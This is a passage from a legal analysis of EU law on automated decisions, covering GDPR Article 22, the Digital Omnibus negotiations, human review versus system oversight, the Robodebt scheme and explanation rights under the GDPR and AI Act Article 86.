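Neither court rulings nor guidelines set a minimum time for a review, but arithmetic can show when a claim of human review is implausible. Suppose one officer at the bank reviews the software's proposed refusals and clears 400 in a seven-hour day. Even without breaks, the officer has only 63 seconds per case to open the file, read the score and the application, look through the account history, decide and record the result. If the officer spends five minutes on each of the 40 most doubtful cases, the other 360 get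 less than 37 seconds each. At ten minutes per file, the bank would need almost ten officers to review all 400 cases in a day.

Some reviews could have been genuine even though the average was 63 seconds. That is enough time to see that an applicant is 16 years old or that the payslips are missing, but far too short to judge whether two years of irregular employment should outweigh a perfect payment record, which is the kind of question the car loan applicant would want someone to consider. A supervisor should therefore ask how long the officer spent on contestable cases, and whether anything in the file other than the score could have changed the outcome. More time would not help an officer who sees only the score or who needs a manager's permission for every approval.

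More recent guidance pays closer attention to reviewers' working conditions. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention, which covers time pressure and software design as well as the reviewer's formal powers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025 and warned against assuming that a person's presence is a sufficient safeguard. Neither document binds a bank, but a court could draw on them when deciding whether a review was real.

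### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about what the "right" in Article 22 means. On one reading, it works like a right to object. A bank may automate its refusals and must involve a human only when an applicant complains. On the other, Article 22 is a prohibition. The bank may not automate its refusals unless an exception applies, even if no one complains.

Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right that people must invoke makes a large difference in practice. Suppose that a lender automatically refuses 10,000 people in a year, that none of the article's exceptions applies, and that 200 of those people object. If Article 22 is only a right to invoke, the lender has to deal with 200 cases. If it is a prohibition, all 10,000 refusals were unlawful, and a data protection authority can act without waiting for an objection.

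The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke, since it refers to a right and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, directly after the right to object. Its structure favours reading it as a prohibition, because requiring explicit consent as an exception would make little sense if an organisation could go ahead until the person objected. The authorities also cite recital 71, under which automated decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden.

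In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle and held that it can be infringed even if the person affected has not invoked it. Where an exception applies, however, the applicant must ask for the safeguard of human intervention, and people who do not know that their refusal was automated are unlikely to ask.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take such decisions, but only under one of the three exceptions. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The proposal would keep the paragraph on safeguards.

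The Commission justified the change on grounds of legal certainty. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, the Commission presented the package as simplification that would preserve the existing standard of fundamental rights protection. Its point about Article 22 was reasonable, because people assessed loan applications long before computers did. If a bank had to show that no human could take the decision, almost no lender could use the contract exception. Business associations welcomed the clarification for similar reasons.

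Digital rights groups and labour organisations objected to the proposal. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, argued that it would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the new necessity test would give companies much more discretion. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also described the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions.

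The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the Commission's version would allow these decisions only in three cases and so would still prohibit them in all others. But removing the word "right" could influence how courts read the article, and it would give companies a new argument against the interpretation in *SCHUFA*. The objection to the necessity test is stronger. At present, the local bank with 30 applications a day has to explain why its officers could not assess them. Under the Commission's text, whether the officers could assess them would no longer matter.

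Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, were divided over how much to change. A first draft in February 2026 appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Presidency, the government that chairs the Council's meetings, reintroduced an amendment in a different form. It explained its reasons in a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the request of several governments, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exceptions and keep its character as an individual right. The exceptions would not change. The clarification about contracts would move to recital 38 to make the article easier to apply.

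The Council of the EU's 21 May draft of the *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept this approach. Under recital 38, an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated solutions would be equally effective, it should choose the less intrusive one.

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions allowed only under an exception | As today |
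| Could a human have taken the decision? | Relevant to whether automation is necessary | Irrelevant, under the article itself | No obstacle to automation, under a recital |
| Human intervention, own view and contesting the decision | Required for the contract and consent exceptions | As today | As today |

The Council's version is milder in form because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. In practice, it may have nearly the same effect as the Commission's, because Article 22 does not define "necessary" and a court would probably use the recital to interpret it. The sentence about less intrusive solutions compares automated systems only with one another and omits human decision-making, the alternative that mattered most under the 2018 guidelines. A bank could then make the decision automatically and offer human review afterwards to applicants who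 ask for it. The word "necessary" would still exclude some uses. For example, a bank does not need to profile an applicant's leisure interests to check whether she can repay.

The Council took until the autumn to agree. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech trade association AAVIT, a group of governments led by Germany had the item removed from the agenda in late June because they wanted more time to assess the package. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed the negotiating mandate on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The German objections that Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

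The October mandate most likely keeps the spring compromise on Article 22. The late changes to the GDPR that the Presidency listed in June did not touch that article. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White summarises the mandate's changes on personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions none on automated decisions. This evidence is indirect, and confirming the exact wording of recital 38 would require checking the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26.

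The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the joint report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft. That suggests resistance to a looser Article 22, but the amendments propose conflicting changes. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb counted 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group alone that it considered harmful to privacy.

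Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so the two institutions will miss the end-of-2026 target that the EU's heads of government set in March. The current wording of Article 22 continues to apply in the meantime. If the contract exception becomes looser, job applicants would probably lose more protection than borrowers, who can still rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

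## Why overseeing a system and reviewing a decision are different

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR can entitle someone to a human review of an automated decision. A loan officer may do both jobs, overseeing the scoring system by confirming each refusal before it goes out, and later reopening a file because the applicant complained. But a bank can do one job well and the other badly. It may correct every disputed refusal while still using faulty software, or repair the software without correcting past refusals.

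| | Overseeing a system | Reviewing a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | Mainly patterns across many outputs, though overseers can also override single ones | One person's file |
| When | While the system is in use | After the decision, usually on request |
| Who does it | People whom the deployer assigns | Someone with the authority to change the decision |
| Who can demand it | A market surveillance authority | The affected person, if Article 22 or another law gives them the right |
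| What they can put right | The system and its later outputs | That person's decision |

Some errors are visible only in a single file. If a credit agency has mixed up an applicant with a namesake who went bankrupt, the software may be working as designed and refusal rates will look normal, but the applicant can spot the mistake at once. Other errors are visible only across many files. A reviewer may find a low score plausible for someone with a short employment history, because only repayment figures for thousands of borrowers would show that such people repay as reliably as everyone else. Reviews also miss errors in the applicant's favour, since hardly anyone disputes a loan they were given, even one they cannot afford.

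### A lender with 2,000 wrong refusals

Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them. If one in ten of those applicants asks for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see, review helps 120 people. The other 1,880 remain wrongly refused, including 80 whose reviews failed and 1,800 who never asked for one.

Better reviewers would make less difference than more requests for review. Reviewers who corrected every wrong refusal put to them would help 200 people, but the existing, imperfect reviewers would help 240 if twice as many people asked.

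Suppose the lender's overseers discover that half of the wrong refusals have one cause, such as software that treats a missing employment date as unemployment. After they fix it, the next 100,000 similar applications produce about 1,000 wrong refusals instead of 2,000. The fix spares roughly eight times as many people as the reviewers helped, but the lender still has to reopen old cases to help people in the earlier batch. If the reviewers had already corrected 60 of the 1,000 refusals that the fault caused, reopening the rest could help another 940 people.

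The overseers might well have found the fault through the reviews, but only if someone recorded why refusals were reversed. If the lender rightly refused 18,000 other people and 5% of them also ask for reviews, the reviewers receive 1,100 requests in all and reverse the refusal in 120 of them, or 11%. A manager who sees only that percentage may conclude that the software is working well, but would probably call the software company after learning that 60 of the 120 reversals involved a missing employment date.

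### Robodebt: 431 rulings and an unchanged method

In Australia, a tribunal rejected the method behind hundreds of individual welfare debts while the government went on using it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015, and the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reported in July 2023. Robodebt did not involve machine learning. The inquiry described a rigid system of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A fixed rule can repeat an error as efficiently as a trained model, so the difference matters little here.

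The rule, income averaging, spread the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the fortnights each employer's record covered. The government then compared the result with what people had declared when they claimed benefits. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and truthfully declare no income while on benefits. If the employer's record covered the whole year, averaging would give the student A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work, and the government would demand some of the benefit back. Students and casual workers were the most likely to be wrongly asked for repayment because their income varies most.

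Before Robodebt, compliance officers had checked the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked employers for information. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or the department did not accept their explanation, it raised a debt, usually without any human involvement. (Two departments ran the scheme, and the distinction between them is not important here.)

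People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which made a fresh decision on the merits. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), Justice Emilios Kyrou, who headed the tribunal, reports the inquiry's finding that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and around 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances. (The responsible minister told Parliament 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) About four in five of these decisions therefore questioned the method. The 114 decisions give averaging weaker support than their number suggests, because the inquiry found that they did not consider the statutory provisions that might make it unlawful, according to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your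 own obituary*.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not legally prove a debt. He had asked the department legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year.

The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's first ruling, and the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. The department also did not appeal against any of the adverse first-tier decisions. It reasoned that it could keep using averaging because some tribunal members accepted it. First-tier decisions were private, but the second tier usually published its rulings, so an appeal would have drawn attention to the problem. Kyrou quotes an internal recommendation from May 2018 against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely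 into the public arena".

The official who managed the appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read Carney's ruling. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her point about volume is reasonable, but a department can notice that the same objection keeps succeeding without everyone reading every decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and raising important ones with senior officials. The head of the department never learned of the adverse rulings.

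The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. By then it had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people, according to the prime minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme received fewer than one adverse ruling for every thousand people affected. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

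In 2023 the prime minister also quoted the inquiry's estimate that running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, for a net cost of A$565 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. These sums bring the net cost to as much as A$1.1 billion. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives a cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the total of the new settlement, A$112 million from an earlier settlement and about A$1.75 billion in cancelled debts, which the government was never entitled to collect.

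The missing reporting system was only part of the problem. Government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, and officials deceived the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Better records of disputes help overseers who want to find a fault, but when officials already know about the fault and want to keep the savings, the records help mainly if outsiders can see them too.

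### Losing the right to a review

Under Article 22, involving a person earlier can cost the applicant a review later. A bank could argue as follows:

1. Article 22 entitles an applicant to human intervention only if the decision was based solely on automated processing.
2. A decision is not based solely on automated processing if someone with the power to change the result genuinely considered the case first.
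3. At this bank, an officer with that power genuinely considers every application before refusing it.
4. The applicant therefore has no right under Article 22 to a human review of her refusal.

The legal commentary in Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* calls the right to human intervention in such cases "without object, because the review has already taken place".

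A bank officer who reads an applicant's file before the decision sees only what the bank has collected. The applicant does not yet know that there is a problem, so she cannot explain that a gap in her employment was parental leave. Article 22 of the GDPR protects her chance to express her view and contest the decision, and a review of the file beforehand doesn't give her the chance to do either.

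There is still a good case for letting banks avoid Article 22 this way. An officer who checks every proposed refusal reaches people who would never complain. In the lender example, reviews on request helped 120 of the 2,000 people wrongly refused. Officers checking beforehand would help as many if they caught 6% of the wrong refusals, and 600 if they caught 30%. But they would have to read all 20,000 proposed refusals, and the gain would go to different people. Someone ready to complain had a 60% chance of success with a review on request, and may now have a 30% chance with no second attempt.

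Courts and authorities have mostly tested the bank's factual claim that an officer genuinely considered the case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber's "human in the loop" defence failed on this point before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Uber had not heard the drivers before deactivating them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court could not point to a case in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. But the drivers had sued for information, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four succeeded. The ruling did not give any of them a new decision on their account.

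A larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million. The French authority, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal. In the Reuters text carried by Euronext, the company also said that it never permanently deactivated accounts for fraud without human review. CNIL's summary does not list permanent fraud deactivations as automated decisions. This is consistent with the regulator having accepted Uber's defence for those cases, though the summary does not say so.

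*SCHUFA* closes another part of the gap, because a lender cannot rely on an officer who reads the file and then simply follows the score. But none of this helps an applicant whose officer reviewed the file properly but made a mistake. The officer might spend ten minutes on her file, ignore the score, and mistake her parental leave for unemployment. Article 22 would not entitle her to a human review, because the decision was not solely automated on any reading of the case law. She would have been entitled to one if the bank had used no officer and relied on the contract exception.

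The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human review of a credit assessment that used automated processing, even if a person also took part. The GDPR gives no equivalent right to a job applicant rejected after a recruiter has genuinely read the CV.

### Connecting disputes to oversight

A lender could connect reviews to oversight without much technology. For every dispute, it would log what the applicant challenged, whether the reviewer changed the result, and why. The people overseeing the system would receive that log regularly and have the authority to act on it. When they found a common cause behind several disputes, they would search old refusals for the same feature and reopen the ones it might have affected.

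Reopening old refusals takes the most work, because the lender does not know in advance which ones were wrong. If 3,000 old files lack an employment date and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 500 hours, or a little over seven working days for ten officers. Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere by then, so the lender would need to ask whether they still want the loan. That seems a modest amount of work to correct up to 940 refusals, though a lender that saves no money by doing it may disagree.

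The law requires parts of this in some sectors. On logging, the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to publish how many complaints they received about their moderation decisions and how often they reversed those decisions. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but those are technical logs, and the Act does not expressly require a bank to keep a register of disputes. Under the GDPR, a bank must be able to show that it complies, so it would be wise to record requests under Article 22, though it does not have to sort them by cause.

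Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive comes closest to directly linking disputes over individual decisions to oversight of the system. If a review finds that an automated decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it and take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The AI Act links disputes to oversight less directly. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, inform the provider, which must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. Disputes would be an obvious source of such data, but the Act lets companies decide whether to use them. The deployer's duties apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027.

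Australia has gone further for public decisions. Its inquiry recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, and the Australian Government accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. As Kyrou described the bill, it required the tribunal's president to inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems found in its cases, and the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. The legislation also revived the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate such problems and has since published its *Social Security Issues Paper*.

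Kyrou would like to think that these rules would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. They would have made Carney's ruling harder to hide. But the rules require the tribunal to report and publish, and an agency can still resist what it is told. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024 and found that most had no agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal outcomes. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on trends and on how often the tribunal overturned decisions. In October that year, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review a different group of welfare debts using its own interpretation of the law, even though a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on its method.

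*Reopening similar cases* has the least legal support. German social law requires benefit authorities to withdraw an unlawful refusal, even after the appeal deadline, once the error comes to light in an individual case. Neither the AI Act nor Article 22 contains a comparable rule for lenders. The GDPR's accuracy principle helps a little. A bank that discovers it has mistakenly recorded 300 people as unemployed must take reasonable steps to correct those records without waiting for complaints, but it does not have to reconsider the loans.

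## Notice and explanation: what a person must be told

The woman who applied for a car loan received a refusal email that gave no reasons. She does not know that software scored her, so if she assumes that an officer read her application and found it too risky, she has little reason to ask for human intervention. Adding a sentence about the scoring system to the refusal email would take little effort and lead to more requests for review, which can help more people than better reviewers would.

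EU law requires organisations to give notice that they use an AI system, usually without being asked, and to explain on request what the system did in a particular case.

### Notice that a system is in use

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people if the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, note that this duty is much broader than the right to an explanation. It applies even if the decision has minor effects and the system only assisted in some way. The breadth makes sense because, without the notice, people often wouldn't know there was anything to ask about.

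The article does not specify what else the notice must contain. Recital 93 expects the deployer to mention the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the same ministry, recommends reading these items into the duty anyway. It also says people should receive the notice before or when the deployer uses the system, and should learn of their right to an explanation no later than in the decision itself. A bank that wanted to do the minimum could put one line in its terms and conditions, which few applicants would remember when they were refused.

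Article 26(11) does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, the applicant relies on Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers data collected from her, and Article 14, which covers data obtained elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Both require the bank to tell her about automated decision-making and give her meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. But this duty is certain only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If an officer genuinely considers each file, the bank can argue that it need not mention automated decision-making, even though every file comes with a score.

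Someone who only suspects that a company used AI is in a difficult position, because the right to an explanation exists only if it did. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a company should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs of AI use, including how common such systems are in the sector. They add that courts should not demand too much of the company, because it is hard to prove that it did not use AI. The Act contains no such rule.

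### Article 86, element by element

Only Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person a direct claim against the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lists several conditions for that claim.

"Any affected person" has the right to ask for an explanation. Legal scholars disagree about whether this includes companies, and Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume that it does. This matters little in lending, because the credit-scoring entry in Annex III covers only systems that assess natural persons. The person asks the deployer, which here is the bank. If a credit agency runs the system and sells the score to a lender, Hospes and colleagues think the person can probably claim an explanation from the agency. The agency could explain the score, but it may not know why the lender chose its threshold.

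Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2 (critical infrastructure). A system that the provider has validly exempted under Article 6(3), for example because it only does preparatory work, is not high-risk, so Article 86 does not apply. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept this, but argue that a deployer cannot avoid the article by saying that it used a high-risk system only for preparatory work. Otherwise, a bank could defeat most requests for an explanation by playing down the role of its own software.

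Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171 uses a narrower phrase, "based mainly upon the output", which a bank could cite if its officer also looked at payslips and account history. Hospes and colleagues argue that the article prevails over the recital, so it is enough that the output was relevant and not merely subordinate. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that can substantially influence the result. The broader reading is more convincing because, under *SCHUFA*, Article 22 of the GDPR already covers scores on which a lender draws strongly, so a narrow Article 86 would add hardly anything.

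The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person similarly seriously in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament's draft also listed "socio-economic well-being", which would plainly have covered a refused loan, but the final text omits this term. Scholars disagree about whether purely financial harm counts, and Hospes and colleagues think it depends on the type and extent of the harm. An applicant who needs the car to get to work has a good case. Her case would be stronger if she suspected that the system gives lower scores to women who have taken parental leave, because discrimination concerns a fundamental right.

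The person can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Hospes and colleagues, explaining the system's role includes saying at what stage the deployer used it, how much it determined the decision, how much discretion it left the human decision-maker, and how that person used that discretion. The "main elements" are less clear. Parliament's draft mentioned the main parameters and "the related input data", but the final text dropped the input data. Hospes and colleagues argue that deployers must still disclose it, because recital 171 says the explanation should help people exercise their rights. They also count the weight of each important factor among the main elements. They report that the legal scholar Hacker generally does not, except where a factor's influence is itself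 a main element of the decision.

Article 86 sets no deadline, form or fee. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which a response is normally free and due within one month. Article 86 is also subject to exceptions in other laws, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR is the law most likely to do so.

### Dun & Bradstreet: an explanation for a €10 phone contract

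Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) answered the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a mobile phone contract.

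A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court documents because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, invoking trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had disclosed a score indicating very good credit standing, which did little to explain why the operator had turned her down.

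The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's administrative court. A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

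The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

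The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest an automated decision, since people can hardly contest reasons they do not understand. If the agency had calculated a different profile for the phone operator, CK could demand to see that profile and learn why it differed from the score she received.

The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case. Companies can therefore no longer refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done, but the process can be slow. When the CJEU ruled, the parties were still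 disputing what CK should receive, more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour. Article 86 has no trade secrets rule of its own, but Hospes and colleagues think the same ban on refusing all information probably applies.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated ones with serious effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
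| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Content | How the company used the person's data to reach the result, and the consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Time limit | Normally one month | None stated |

### Two explanations of the same refusal

Suppose the applicant asks the bank why it refused her loan, and the bank replies:

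> We assessed your application with an automated system that takes into account your income, employment, payment history and existing debts. Your overall result did not meet our lending criteria.

The notice may be accurate, but the applicant cannot do anything with it because she still does not know which of the four factors counted against her or whether the bank has the right facts. The bank could send the same text to every applicant it refuses. Sending her the full formula, with 200 variables and their weights, would not help either.

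A useful reply could be just as short:

> Our system gave you 412 points, and we lend only to applicants with at least 450. The largest deduction, 50 points, was for a period without employment from March 2024 to February 2025. Without that deduction, you would have scored 462. An officer saw the score and confirmed the refusal, but did not open your bank statements.

The applicant can now reply that she was on parental leave and still had her job, and attach a letter from her employer. She knows that this correction alone would have put her above the threshold. The last sentence also helps her, because an officer who only confirmed the score may not have been meaningfully involved, in which case she could claim human review under Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) does not expressly require the bank to describe the officer's part, but Article 86 requires it to explain the AI system's role, which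 is hard to do without mentioning the officer.

An explanation of what would have changed the result can be incomplete, because several different changes might have done so. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €900 more income a month, without mentioning the employment gap. She would learn how to qualify next year but not that the bank had made a mistake. An explanation meant to help her challenge the decision should therefore include the facts that counted most against her, particularly those the bank could have got wrong.

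### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Omnibus postponed Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, until December 2027. But Article 86 is not on the amended list of postponed provisions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

An applicant seeking an explanation today could argue that the legislature chose to leave Article 86 off the list of postponed provisions when it rewrote that list. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and the annex already exists and names credit scoring. A court can see that the bank's software is covered by the annex without relying on the postponed duties of providers and deployers. If the right were instead delayed by 16 months, the August 2026 date would have no practical effect for Article 86. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) warns companies in general terms against assuming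 a blanket postponement and advises them to check the date of each provision.

The bank could answer that Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III, and that no listed system is high-risk until Article 6 applies. If listing were enough, the right would also be broader now than later, because the exemptions in Article 6(3) are postponed too. Other parts of Chapter IX, such as the duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale, also make little sense before the category exists, which suggests that the legislature simply did not adjust the chapter. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes "the rules on high-risk AI systems" as postponed to December 2027. That phrase is broad enough to include Article 86, but a press release summary is not conclusive.

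The bank could also cite Article 111(2), which exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. As quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, it limits the application of "this Regulation", not just of Chapter III. It covers operators, including deployers, and Article 86 is part of the Regulation. Taken literally, this wording means that a scoring system already on the market does not trigger Article 86 now and may never do so.

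Official or scholarly views on this specific conflict are hard to find. National courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86, but both references date from before August 2026. In the Official Journal's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), a Sofia court asks what a consumer may learn about a service provider's automated decisions. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the court also asks about the source code and whether a judge must carry out any human review. A second reference, case C-245/25, concerns AI in expert reports, and EU Law Radar quotes a question about whether the right is satisfied if the expert has checked the AI's result with professional skill and experience. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May, when the article did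 not apply under any interpretation, that neither case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet".

The bank has the better argument, mainly because of Article 111(2). An applicant loses nothing by citing Article 86 in her request, but she should also base the request on the GDPR.

### How much Article 86 adds to the GDPR

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, wants a strong reading of Article 86. Its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the principles of *Dun & Bradstreet* should apply there too, because the GDPR and the AI Act both require "meaningful" explanations and both aim to help people use their other rights. BEUC counts the right to complain to a market surveillance authority among those rights, so it wants explanations to let consumers recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human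 oversight or biased data. It also wants deployers to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse an explanation.

Linking explanations to complaints is sensible, since a complaint that names a specific fault is more useful to an authority than one that expresses general unease. But Article 86 entitles people to learn about the decision and the system's role in it, which is much narrower than a duty to disclose how the provider validated its software. The demand for unprompted explanations also goes beyond a right "to obtain" one. BEUC asks for official guidelines on these points, and for new legislation if those prove insufficient.

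Critics reply that Article 86 adds little. According to Hospes and colleagues, these critics, including the commentator Kelder, point out that the Commission deliberately left a right to an explanation out of its proposal because the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight already served the purpose. This argument is weak, because those rules do not require a bank to explain anything to an applicant. The critics' objection that Article 86 overlaps with the GDPR is stronger. Even Wendehorst and Dorffner, who trace Article 86 at least indirectly to proposals Wendehorst made for the ministry, concede that *SCHUFA* removed much of the need for a separate right.

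The clause that makes Article 86 subordinate to other EU law adds to the doubt. BEUC accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Hospes and colleagues think a person can use both rights because their content differs, but they acknowledge a counter-argument from the drafting history. Parliament's version expressly applied independently of the GDPR, and the final text replaced that sentence with the present clause. In practice, the answer would mostly affect whether a person can get an explanation of the system's role, which only Article 86 mentions.

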